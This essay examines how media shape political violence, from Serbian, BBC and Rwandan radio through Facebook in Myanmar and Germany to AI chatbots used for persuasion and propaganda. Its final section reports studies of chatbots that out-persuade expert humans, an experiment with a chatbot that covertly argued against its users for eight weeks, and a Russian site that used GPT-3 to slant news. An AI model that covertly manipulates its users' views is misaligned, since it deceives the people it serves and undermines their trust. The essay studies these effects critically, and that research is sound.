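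Students who heard either Serbian station rated Serbs less warmly and were less willing to work with them. The effect was larger for RTS, which suggests that the nationalist material mattered more than the reminder that Serbs lived nearby. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. But the students answered within minutes of listening, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Each group also sat in its own classroom, so one student's angry reaction to the song could have influenced the others. RTS did not significantly increase support for the extreme nationalists, and it raised the ranking of the moderate nationalists, who had lost votes in the villages.

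The broadcasters were addressing Serbs in Serbia and probably were not trying to change Croats' minds, so this was not quite a backfire. The researchers point out that anyone who wanted to reach Croats would have put the transmitters closer to the border. The same programme can reassure Serbs that their nation has nothing to be ashamed of and convince Croats that their old enemy has not changed. Croats in Eastern Slavonia could hear the other side's hatred for themselves, whereas in the French Wars of Religion, Protestant and Catholic writers had to describe it to their own readers.

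Foreign broadcasts do not always have this effect. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that West German television made East Germans more content with their communist government, mostly because it was entertaining.

### The BBC and the Italian partisans

A foreign station can also try to stir up a population deliberately. After the Allies invaded Italy in 1943, German forces occupied the centre and north with the help of Italian fascists loyal to Benito Mussolini. Partisans fought them in small, scattered brigades that had trouble communicating. The BBC's Italian service, which Italians called Radio Londra, broadcast for more than four hours a day, giving war news and encouragement. After many of the bulletins, an announcer read out coded messages, such as "The hen laid an egg", that told particular brigades where aircraft would drop weapons, what to sabotage or which areas the Allies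 were about to bomb.

Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*, used sunspots to measure the effect of these broadcasts. The BBC's transmitters were in Britain, so its medium-wave signal reached Italy at night by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Hills hardly affected a signal that came from above, but reception was generally worse when there were more sunspots. The size of the change depended on a town's distance from the transmitters. In a given month, reception could improve a good deal in one town and only slightly in another, and nobody at the time could predict which.

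The researchers compared each municipality with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country in the same month. They studied 5,873 municipalities, mostly in central and northern Italy, during the year or so around the liberation of the nearest provincial capital. Because no monthly record of partisan attacks exists, they instead counted killings by German and fascist forces in response to resistance, using an atlas by Italian and German historians.

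| Type of violent episode | Average per municipality per month | Estimated increase with a one-standard-deviation better signal |
|---|---|---|
| Related to resistance, all victims | 0.051 | 0.157 |
| Related to resistance, civilian victims | 0.024 | 0.108 |
| Related to resistance, partisan victims | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Formal retaliations only | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Unrelated to resistance | 0.010 | 0.022 (not significant) |

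The increase in resistance-related episodes is about three times the average, or about twice the average in a statistical model better suited to rare events. Both figures may exaggerate the effect of sunspots, because the standard deviation they are based on includes permanent differences between north and south. The comparison removes those differences, and the month-to-month changes that remain are smaller. As a further check, the researchers replaced the real signal 1,000 times with signals calculated from sunspots after the war. Hardly any of these false signals produced an effect as large as the real one.

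Most of the evidence suggests that the BBC had this effect through coordination. Violence rose in months with good reception, but good reception in earlier months made no difference, as it should have if the BBC had persuaded people. Places with better wartime reception also did not vote differently in 1946. The effect on violence was stronger close to liberation, when partisan attacks were most useful to the Allies. It was weaker in months when the Allies were bombing German-held infrastructure, possibly because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away.

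Two results fit this explanation less well. If the broadcasts worked by directing partisans, they should have mattered much more in municipalities where a brigade was active, but the effect there was only about 7% larger. The estimated effect on violence unrelated to resistance is about twice the average for such violence, nearly as large in proportion as the effect on retaliations. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it leaves open the possibility that something else was making the occupiers more violent in those months. The main effect also shrinks and loses statistical significance when the researchers include months when the front was far away. They expected a smaller effect in those months because partisans had less need to coordinate with the Allies.

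Each additional attack that RTLM caused was plainly a harm, but more reprisals in Italy suggest that partisans were fighting an occupying army more effectively. Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that the BBC's strategy worked, and take the Germans' violent reaction as confirmation that the partisans were hitting the right targets. But the partisans hid after attacking, so the Germans often killed unarmed villagers who had not chosen that risk. The study does not estimate whether the resistance shortened the occupation, or by how much, so it cannot show that the gain was worth these deaths. Counting the deaths cannot settle the question either, because some Italians were willing to die to end the occupation and the count does not show what would have happened without resistance.

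The BBC was no more neutral than the stations it opposed. *The war of nerves* (Lo Biundo, 2015) describes a conflict of interest in the BBC's earlier broadcasts, which were meant to support Italians' morale while representing a country at war with Italy. A British directive of 1940 nevertheless told broadcasters to give Italians facts first, because their own government had "starved" them of the truth. In Sicily, 61% of respondents to a 1943 survey said they listened to the BBC. Accurate news served Britain's interests, since partisans who trusted the station would act on its messages.

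### Calling rebels home

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group formed in northern Uganda in the late 1980s, became notorious for abducting children and making them fight. It later moved into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. Local stations in Uganda had for years been asking its fighters to come home, and international organisations brought similar messages to the new areas. Some broadcasts addressed particular rebels directly, as Ross describes in *Can Radios Stop the Lord’s Resistance Army in Congo?*, whereas RTLM had named people on the air to get them killed.

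Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, tested whether the messages worked. They collected data on when and where stations broadcast them, divided the region into small squares and tracked the violence in each. Reception again depended partly on terrain, so they could check whether violence fell more in squares with reception than in similar squares without it.

The broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. But the remaining fighters still needed food, and an earlier version of *The Reach of Radio* reports that the LRA looted more as it lost men. According to the American Economic Association, the messages worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when peanut prices were high, though the researchers could not establish why. High peanut prices may have made life in the bush more attractive, because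 armed men can eat stolen peanuts or sell them easily.

Fighters move around, which complicates this design. If commanders learned to keep their men away from places with reception, some of the violence would have moved to squares without reception, and the study would overstate how much the broadcasts reduced violence in the region as a whole.

It is also unclear how well the messages would have worked on their own. A staff member of Invisible Children, an American charity that supported the broadcasts, told Ross that fighters rarely defected unless the LRA was under military threat. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) notes that the messaging operated in collaboration with military forces. Comparing squares with and without reception accounts for this only if the soldiers were equally active in both. Even then, the comparison shows only what radio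 adds to military pressure.

Much of the broadcasts' effect may have come from coordination rather than persuasion. Abducted fighters already knew that life in the LRA was bad, but they needed to know whether soldiers would shoot them if they surrendered and whether their families would take them back. Genocidal radio can give killers the same kind of assurance. The peace broadcasts also served one side of the war, since each defection helped the armies pursuing the LRA.

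### Rwandan radio after the genocide

The RPF has governed Rwanda since winning the war in 1994, and has used radio to try to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a shared Rwandan one. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, compared Rwandans whose exposure to the government's broadcasts differed because of the country's mountains. They measured attitudes through field experiments, using controlled tasks normally done in a laboratory. This matters because Rwandans know what the government wants them to say about ethnicity and may give a surveyor that answer.

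People with more exposure to the broadcasts thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them face to face. Blouin and Mukand argue that the change was more than cosmetic. But a mountain that blocks a signal can also make a village harder for officials, traders and aid workers to reach, and contact with outsiders might itself increase trust.

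The government's campaign was also politically useful. If Rwandans are only Rwandans, it is harder to complain in public that one group holds most of the power. *Genocide and Media* notes that human rights and press freedom activists have accused the government of using the memory of "hate media" as an excuse for censorship. The finding that state radio increased trust does not refute that accusation. A ruling party can use the same broadcasts to reduce hatred between citizens and to silence its critics, and a study of trust would measure only the first effect.

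An experiment can avoid the problem of mountains by deciding who listens to what. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran one for a year in Rwanda, described in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). One group listened to a radio soap opera about two fictional communities, with messages about prejudice, violence and trauma. The control group listened to a soap opera about health, so that both groups followed a story and only the messages differed.

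The drama about conflict changed listeners' ideas about social norms, meaning what other people do and approve of, and some of their behaviour, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. The effects concerned subjects such as intermarriage, trust, cooperation and willingness to disagree openly. For example, a listener might still dislike the idea of a Tutsi son-in-law but keep his objection to himself because he now thinks his neighbours would accept one. In the terms used for the other cases, this is closer to coordination than persuasion. Paluck found signs that emotion and group discussion helped produce these effects.

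The two Rwandan studies may not conflict, since years of state radio could change attitudes that a year of drama did not. People may also be less honest in what they say they believe than in how they act. But the experiment is better evidence that the programme caused the change, because listeners were assigned to it at random. It measured what they said and did in peacetime, so it does not show that they would refuse to take part if mass killing began again.

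Discussion can also do harm. In a later experiment in eastern Congo, Paluck studied a similar soap opera, which in some areas came with a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it. People who heard the talk show discussed the issues more, but they were less tolerant than people who heard only the soap opera, and less willing to help members of groups they disliked.

### Comparing countries

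Some researchers have compared many countries, which avoids studying only the catastrophes. But their evidence about causes is weaker, because countries differ from each other in many more ways than two villages on either side of a hill do.

*Peace is in the air* (2024) examined monthly battle deaths in 51 United Nations peacekeeping missions between 1992 and 2014. After adjusting for lasting differences between missions and for trends common to all of them, it found that fewer people died in battle when the UN was broadcasting peaceful messages by radio. It suggests this is because radio spreads reliable information and makes it easier for each side to trust the other's promises. But the UN may also find it easier to open a station where a truce is already holding. If so, that would explain the link between broadcasts and fewer deaths at least as much as any effect of the broadcasts.

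The political scientist Camber Warren compared countries since the Second World War and found that those where more people had access to newspapers, radio and television were much less likely to have a civil war. He argues that mass media favour whoever can reach the largest audience, usually the state, and so help governments win more loyalty than rebels can. But richer and better-run countries have both more radios and fewer rebellions, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this.

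Even if Warren is right, fewer civil wars do not necessarily mean less killing. Nazi Germany had excellent radio coverage and no civil war, and its government murdered millions of people. A medium that makes rebellion harder protects citizens from civil war, but it can leave them less protected against the state.

Mobile phones are a useful comparison because they help people talk to each other without a government or station controlling what they hear. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and found that organised violence was more likely in squares with mobile coverage. They think phones helped armed groups coordinate. Phone companies build masts where people and money are, which are also places worth fighting over, so the researchers used several methods to try to separate the effect of coverage from these differences.

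A harder problem is that their record of violence came largely from news reports. The political scientist Nils Weidmann pointed out that journalists learn about an attack more easily if witnesses can phone them, so part of the apparent increase in violence may be an increase in reporting.

In Iraq, by contrast, Weidmann and Jacob Shapiro found that insurgent attacks fell as the mobile network expanded, perhaps because residents could inform on insurgents without being seen and security forces could listen to calls. The network also made it easier for insurgents to coordinate, but it seems to have helped their opponents more.

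## Facebook in Myanmar: a medium that served a faction without being loyal to it

Mobile phones reached most of Myanmar within a few years of 2014, and for many new users Facebook was effectively the internet. Facebook's American owner, now called Meta, had no stake in the country's ethnic conflicts and wanted people to spend time on the site so that it could sell advertising. Myanmar's army secretly ran popular Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and in 2017 it killed thousands of Rohingya.

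### How Facebook became the internet

Under military rule, a SIM card in Myanmar could cost hundreds of dollars, and hardly anyone was online. A reforming government then licensed two foreign phone companies, and from 2014 the price fell to about $1.50. Rohingya refugees who sued Meta in the United States alleged that it arranged with phone companies to install Facebook on phones before sale, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). By 2018 Facebook had some 20 million users in a population of 50 million, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

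The company hired people at a much lower rate. A Reuters investigation in August 2018 found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts could speak Burmese. The refugees also alleged that users could post in Burmese but had to report abuse through a form in English.

An early warning came in July 2014, when a false story that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook with the help of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk. Two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Wired later reported that the violence stopped after officials blocked Facebook. But officials also imposed a curfew, so it is unclear which measure worked.

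### Ranking by engagement

Facebook does not show users every post by their friends and the pages they follow. It estimates how likely each user is to respond to each post, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In simplified form the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the user will respond in a particular way, such as liking, commenting or sharing, and $w_k$ is the weight that the company gives that response.

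The Ninth Circuit illustrates the refugees' theory with two imaginary posts, one giving a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and the other falsely claiming that Rohingya are plotting against Buddhists. Suppose a like counts for 1, a comment for 5 and a share for 10 (these numbers are invented).

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17 |
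| Plot | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.51 |

Fewer people like the post about the plot, but it scores three times as high. Some of its comments may come from people who say it is a lie, and those comments raise its score too.

The gap widens as people share the posts. If every share puts a post in front of 100 new people, 1,000 readers of the recipe bring in 200 more, who bring in 40, and the recipe stops spreading after about 1,250 readers. For the plot, the first 1,000 readers bring in 2,000 more, who bring in 4,000, who bring in 8,000. Whoever posted about the plot also sees what gets a response and writes more of it.

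A formula that counts responses can favour the larger group even if it treats all users alike, because that group produces more responses. Buddhists were the great majority in Myanmar, so a rumour that frightened them could collect far more comments than anything the Rohingya wrote in reply. Nothing in the formula refers to either group, and the refugees did not allege that the company preferred one kind of content to another.

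It is unclear how much difference Facebook's ranking of posts made in Myanmar. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that from 2017 Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, which would have helped posts that made people angry. But when researchers working with Meta gave some American users a chronological feed during the 2020 election, the users saw less abusive language but were not measurably less polarised after three months. That experiment is weak evidence about a country where people had been online for three years, but it does show that the ranking formula alone is not enough to infer an effect on people.

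### The army's pages

Communal violence in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, killed about 200 people in 2012 and drove some 140,000 from their homes. Only about 1% of people in Myanmar were online then, so the hostility that later spread on Facebook had already led to killings before the platform was widely used.

On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers, and civilians who joined them, killed at least 10,000 people, destroyed all or part of about 392 villages and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice accepted these figures in November 2026, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

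In October 2018 The New York Times reported that as many as 700 soldiers had worked on a covert Facebook operation that began several years before the massacres. They set up pages about pop stars, models and other light subjects, built a following, and then used the pages for propaganda. A commentary that Transcend reposted argues that this should complicate the debate about Facebook's responsibility. The commentary is right, because a page with a large following could have delivered much of its propaganda even if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order.

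The disguise also mattered because a person who followed a page for news about a singer didn't have the reason to be cautious that RTLM's listeners had. One side had openly founded RTLM, so Rwandans knew roughly whose side it was on, and many discounted what they heard.

The best evidence about the network is the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). The Mechanism, a United Nations body that collects evidence for prosecutors, analysed posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Meta removed in August 2018. The period begins 55 days before the ARSA attacks. Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military's spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech* reports a total of more than 10,000 hateful posts. The pages looked unrelated, but they shared administrators and internet addresses with each other and with the army, and often published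 identical material within minutes of each other. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the army had acted in a "systematic and coordinated" way.

This is strong evidence of who wrote the posts, but weaker evidence of their effect. More than 200 comments under one post called for people to shoot, kill or expel Rohingya. But the commenters may already have hated Rohingya, or the operation could have invented them, as it did the fan pages.

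### What the other investigators could show

The United Nations had sent investigators much earlier. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chairman of its Fact-Finding Mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018), which the Mission completed that August, is worded more carefully. It calls Facebook "a useful instrument" for those who wanted to spread hate and, in a passage that Silicon Republic quotes, calls for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to violence. People still quote Darusman's phrase as if it were the Mission's finding.

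The limits of the Mission's evidence explain the caution. It had 875 in-depth interviews, mostly with victims and witnesses, along with satellite images and the posts themselves. Such material can establish that soldiers burned a village and that a general called the Rohingya an unfinished problem, but not what the soldiers or their neighbours would have done without Facebook. The Mission asked the company for data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar and regretted that it received none.

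Facebook meanwhile commissioned and paid for its own assessment by BSR, a consultancy, which kept control of the text. BSR carried out the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018. Using a method based on the UN's principles for business and human rights, it identified harms, ranked them by seriousness and recommended remedies. BSR accepted that people had used Facebook to incite violence, but it said that nobody fully understood the relationship between posts and offline harm, and it did not try to measure that relationship. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the result "anodyne" and disputed news reports that treated it as a confession.

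Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest accusation, that Meta's algorithms actively amplified hatred and that the company "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty drew on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on internal documents that earlier investigators lacked, which the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. In one document, from 2019, staff wrote that they had compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. According to another, more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, whom Facebook had banned in 2018, came from Facebook suggesting it to people after they watched something else.

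That last figure is the most direct published evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it describes only one video and comes from a 2020 document. It shows that the system could promote a preacher of hatred to people who had not looked for him. Linking this to the killings of 2017 would require knowing how many people saw such material then and how many of them behaved differently because of it. Amnesty's claim that Meta contributed to the harm rests on a standard from human rights law that does not require such an estimate.

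*Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) objects that most of this work looks only at posts that vilify the Rohingya. It argues that such posts deserve action whatever their effect, but that an inquiry into the causes of violence must also consider other content. This correction is useful because a post that praises the army, or reports that the men of the next village are forming a guard, could coordinate an attack better than an insult would, even if it doesn't mention the victims.

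Coordination also looks the more plausible route for much of the violence. Soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing. Facebook might have helped to recruit the civilians who joined them and reassured the generals that the majority would not object. Nobody has measured either effect, and no study compares villages in Rakhine that had mobile coverage in 2017 with similar ones that did not.

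### The judgment and the lawsuit

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has eight paragraphs on what the judges call the "Facebook military network". The judges found that the army had used this network to spread hatred of the Rohingya widely (quoted in Staschen 2026).

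The judges used the posts as evidence of what the army intended. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes their view that Myanmar's conduct portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat" and so helped create a climate for destroying them. Propaganda can be evidence of its author's intentions even if nobody reads it. But the court held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, which was the question closest to Facebook's influence over ordinary people.

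Meta was not a party to that case. For years it had described itself as a neutral platform that had moderated too little and that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). When the BSR assessment appeared, the company agreed it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year and preserving the deleted pages for investigators. The Mechanism's work on the army's network depended on Meta keeping such data.

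The refugees sued in late 2021 for at least $150 billion, arguing that Facebook was a defective product because its design rewarded and amplified incitement. A district court dismissed the case because they had sued too late. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of a 1996 law, which prevents American courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users write. Under that court's precedents, choosing which posts to show people counts as publishing.

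All three judges followed those precedents but criticised them. Judges Berzon and Fletcher urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 should cover recommendations, and Judge Nelson wrote that the court had turned the law into an all-purpose shield. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that in June 2026 Meta opposed the refugees' request for a rehearing by the full court. The litigation has not tested whether Facebook caused any of the violence, because the judges assumed for the sake of argument that the refugees' allegations were true.

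### When Facebook went down in Germany

The nearest thing to a causal estimate comes from Germany, which took in about a million asylum seekers in 2015 and had many arson attacks and assaults against them. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examined whether Facebook helped turn hostility into attacks, using data on 3,335 attacks over about two years.

They measured the national mood on Facebook by counting, week by week, how many posts about refugees appeared on the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party. They then asked whether attacks rose more in such weeks in towns where more people used Facebook. In simplified form,

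$$A_{it} = \beta P_t F_i + \delta P_t F_i O_{it} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $A_{it}$ is attacks in town $i$ in week $t$, $P_t$ is the number of posts, $F_i$ is local Facebook use and $O_{it}$ is 1 if Facebook or the internet was down and 0 otherwise. As in the study of German radio, $\alpha_i$ and $\tau_t$ are constants, here for each town and each week.

The first coefficient, $\beta$, was positive, but Facebook may not be the cause. Towns with many AfD supporters on Facebook might react more strongly to bad news about refugees however they hear it. The outages help to rule this out because they don't change a town's politics. If Facebook was spreading the hostility, the correlation should disappear during an outage, so that $\beta + \delta$ is about zero. Müller and Schwarz found this, writing that outages "fully undo" the correlation. They told The New York Times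 in 2018 that the effect accounted for about a tenth of all the attacks, which would be some 330.

The effect was also smaller when other news distracted people, and it did not appear for posts on other subjects. If Facebook had given readers lasting new beliefs about refugees, a short outage would not have removed the effect. Facebook looks more like a trigger for people who were already hostile. The BBC's messages to Italian partisans similarly mattered only in the month when the partisans could hear them.

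Critics focused on the data. Facebook does not publish user numbers by town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated them from the locations of people active on the AfD's page and, for Facebook use in general, on Nutella's page. These people may not be typical users, although random errors would tend to hide an effect, as in the RTLM data. The outages are a bigger problem, because a local internet failure cuts off messaging apps and news sites along with Facebook, while failures of Facebook alone were few, short and nationwide. Outages may also have delayed attacks rather than prevented them. The abstract of the published version no longer includes the words "fully undo".

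The estimate is still credible enough to take seriously, and the tenth happens to match the best-known figure for RTLM. But it would be wrong to apply it to Myanmar, because the German attackers were private citizens whom the police were trying to arrest. If the result carries over at all, it applies to riots like the one in Mandalay, not to an army that burned villages under orders.

### Faithful and indifferent instruments

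RTLM reliably served the people who founded it. Facebook also served its owner, but its owner wanted attention, and the platform was not designed to favor a side in the conflict. Such a medium helps whichever side learns to exploit what it is designed to maximize. The German printers of the 1520s similarly printed whatever sold, but they could read what they printed, whereas most of Facebook's staff could not read Burmese. A chatbot could reliably serve one side, as RTLM did, or help any side that learns to exploit it, as Facebook did, depending on what its makers trained it to pursue.

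When a medium that does what its controller wants causes harm, it is usually clear who is responsible, and whoever takes control can redirect it quickly. The Nazis did this with German radio within weeks in 1933. But the controller wants the harm, so complaints achieve nothing, as Rwanda's information ministry found with RTLM.

Meta had no such attachment to Myanmar's army. On 27 August 2018, the day the Fact-Finding Mission published its report, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. After the army seized power in February 2021, Facebook banned the army altogether. The army had spent years building its pages, but a company in California could remove them without force once it decided they had become an embarrassment.

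The decision came a year too late for the Rohingya, partly because an owner who does not care about a conflict has little reason to watch it, and partly because the army hid its activity behind fan pages. An owner who does act can also misjudge the sides. In September 2017, during the massacres, Facebook banned ARSA as a dangerous organisation but left the army's pages up for another eleven months.

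Removing pages also leaves in place Meta's incentive to promote posts that hold people's attention. *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (Opinio Juris, 2018) argued that deleting accounts would not be enough if the ranking itself promoted hateful posts. Deleting an army's pages costs Meta almost nothing, but a ranking that held people's attention less well would reduce its advertising revenue. Meta therefore has good reason to delete pages and put off changing the ranking.

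Governments can change that calculation. From 2018, Germany's NetzDG law made large platforms delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk heavy fines. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is encouraging because the law did not change the ranking formula or anyone's opinions. But it needed a state that wanted to protect refugees. In Myanmar the state was itself exploiting Facebook, and would probably have used such a law against its critics.

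A medium that isn't loyal to a faction is therefore easier to correct than one that is, as long as people outside the faction can put pressure on its owner and keep it up. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge of abuse against Rohingya refugees in other Southeast Asian countries and criticizes social media companies for retreating from moderation. In Myanmar, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* tracked 232 hateful posts on Facebook, roughly a decade after the campaigns against the Rohingya began. Facebook's systems removed about half of them, and the Rohingya were still the main target.

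## AI systems that take a side

A chatbot writes its own messages and replies to the people who read them, whereas Facebook's ranking could only promote posts that people had written. Hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot every week, and governments at war already make propaganda with AI. But nobody has measured whether an AI system made any group more violent, so for now the comparison with radio rests on studies of opinions and elections, and on how propagandists have used AI.

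### How well chatbots persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team based largely at Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, tested AI against the best human persuaders they could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

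| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Most of them then spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, still below the AI's, and the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

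The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. It normally sent about 294 words in under a second. When it had to send about 55 words after a minute and a half, it tied with the debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The AI's advantage seems to come more from how much it can say than from any special insight into people.

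*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, supports the same conclusion. The AI was about as effective when it simply supplied relevant facts as when it was instructed to persuade. It was much less effective when the researchers barred it from using evidence.

Hackenburg's fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

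When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

The participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to eight weeks with either an unmodified chatbot or one that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Some of the people with the unmodified chatbot then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

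Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Their result might not hold in a war, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, and people under attack would presumably ask about the war far more often than most people ask about economic policy.

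Neither study measured violence, and giving a few pence to a charity is very different from joining a roadblock. The studies of RTLM counted prosecutions rather than changes on a rating scale, so the results cannot be used to calculate how dangerous a chatbot is relative to a radio station.

### Getting people to listen

Some researchers doubt that better arguments would help a propagandist much. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that people are much less gullible than most writers on propaganda assume, and that they mainly accept messages that fit what they already think or come from someone they trust. In 2023 he and the media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied this argument to generative AI. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that demand for them was limited, so producing more would change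 little.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots persuade people who talk to them, but despite the newer experiments he still argues that getting someone's attention is the difficult part. He cites an estimate that AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving but not a transformative one.

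*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the American midterm elections of 2026 sent voters text messages from AI chatbots, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that contacted 100,000 voters would hear from 1,700 and have long conversations with 170 to 340. Tadepalli adds that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements and lost badly. Their loss is weaker evidence than the reply rate that AI persuasion had little effect, since they might have lost by more without the advertisements.

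All this concerns messages from strangers, but a company that altered an assistant people already used would have their attention from the start. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, argued that friends and partners influence people far more than strangers do, and that persuasion has always been limited by the personal time people can give, a limit AI removes. The eight-week experiment was a first test of that idea, and its result would disappoint anyone hoping to exploit it, but it does not show how much influence an AI companion could have over years.

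An AI's influence also depends on trust. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British political issues in the experiment. An openly partisan AI would presumably lose influence too. A faction therefore has a reason to hide whose side its AI is on, just as Myanmar's army hid its role in running fan pages for pop stars.

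### Propaganda from Ukraine to Iran

The clearest record of a propagandist adopting AI comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation that spread false stories about Ukraine. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023.

Until September of that year, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers know this because the site accidentally published notes from the model, including one explaining that an article "adopts a cynical tone" towards the American government and NATO. The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the change. It also covered more subjects, since it could now take a story from a mainstream outlet and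 add the slant it wanted. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones.

The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The site's most successful stories were invented. For example, tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The study cannot show how much AI contributed to that success, or whether the site changed anyone's view of the war.

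Interviews with people who make and fight propaganda also suggest that AI mostly saves labour. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Propaganda* that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The creators valued AI because it helped them work quickly across languages and formats. In Rwanda, an "AI-empowered" network has supported the ruling party, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024).

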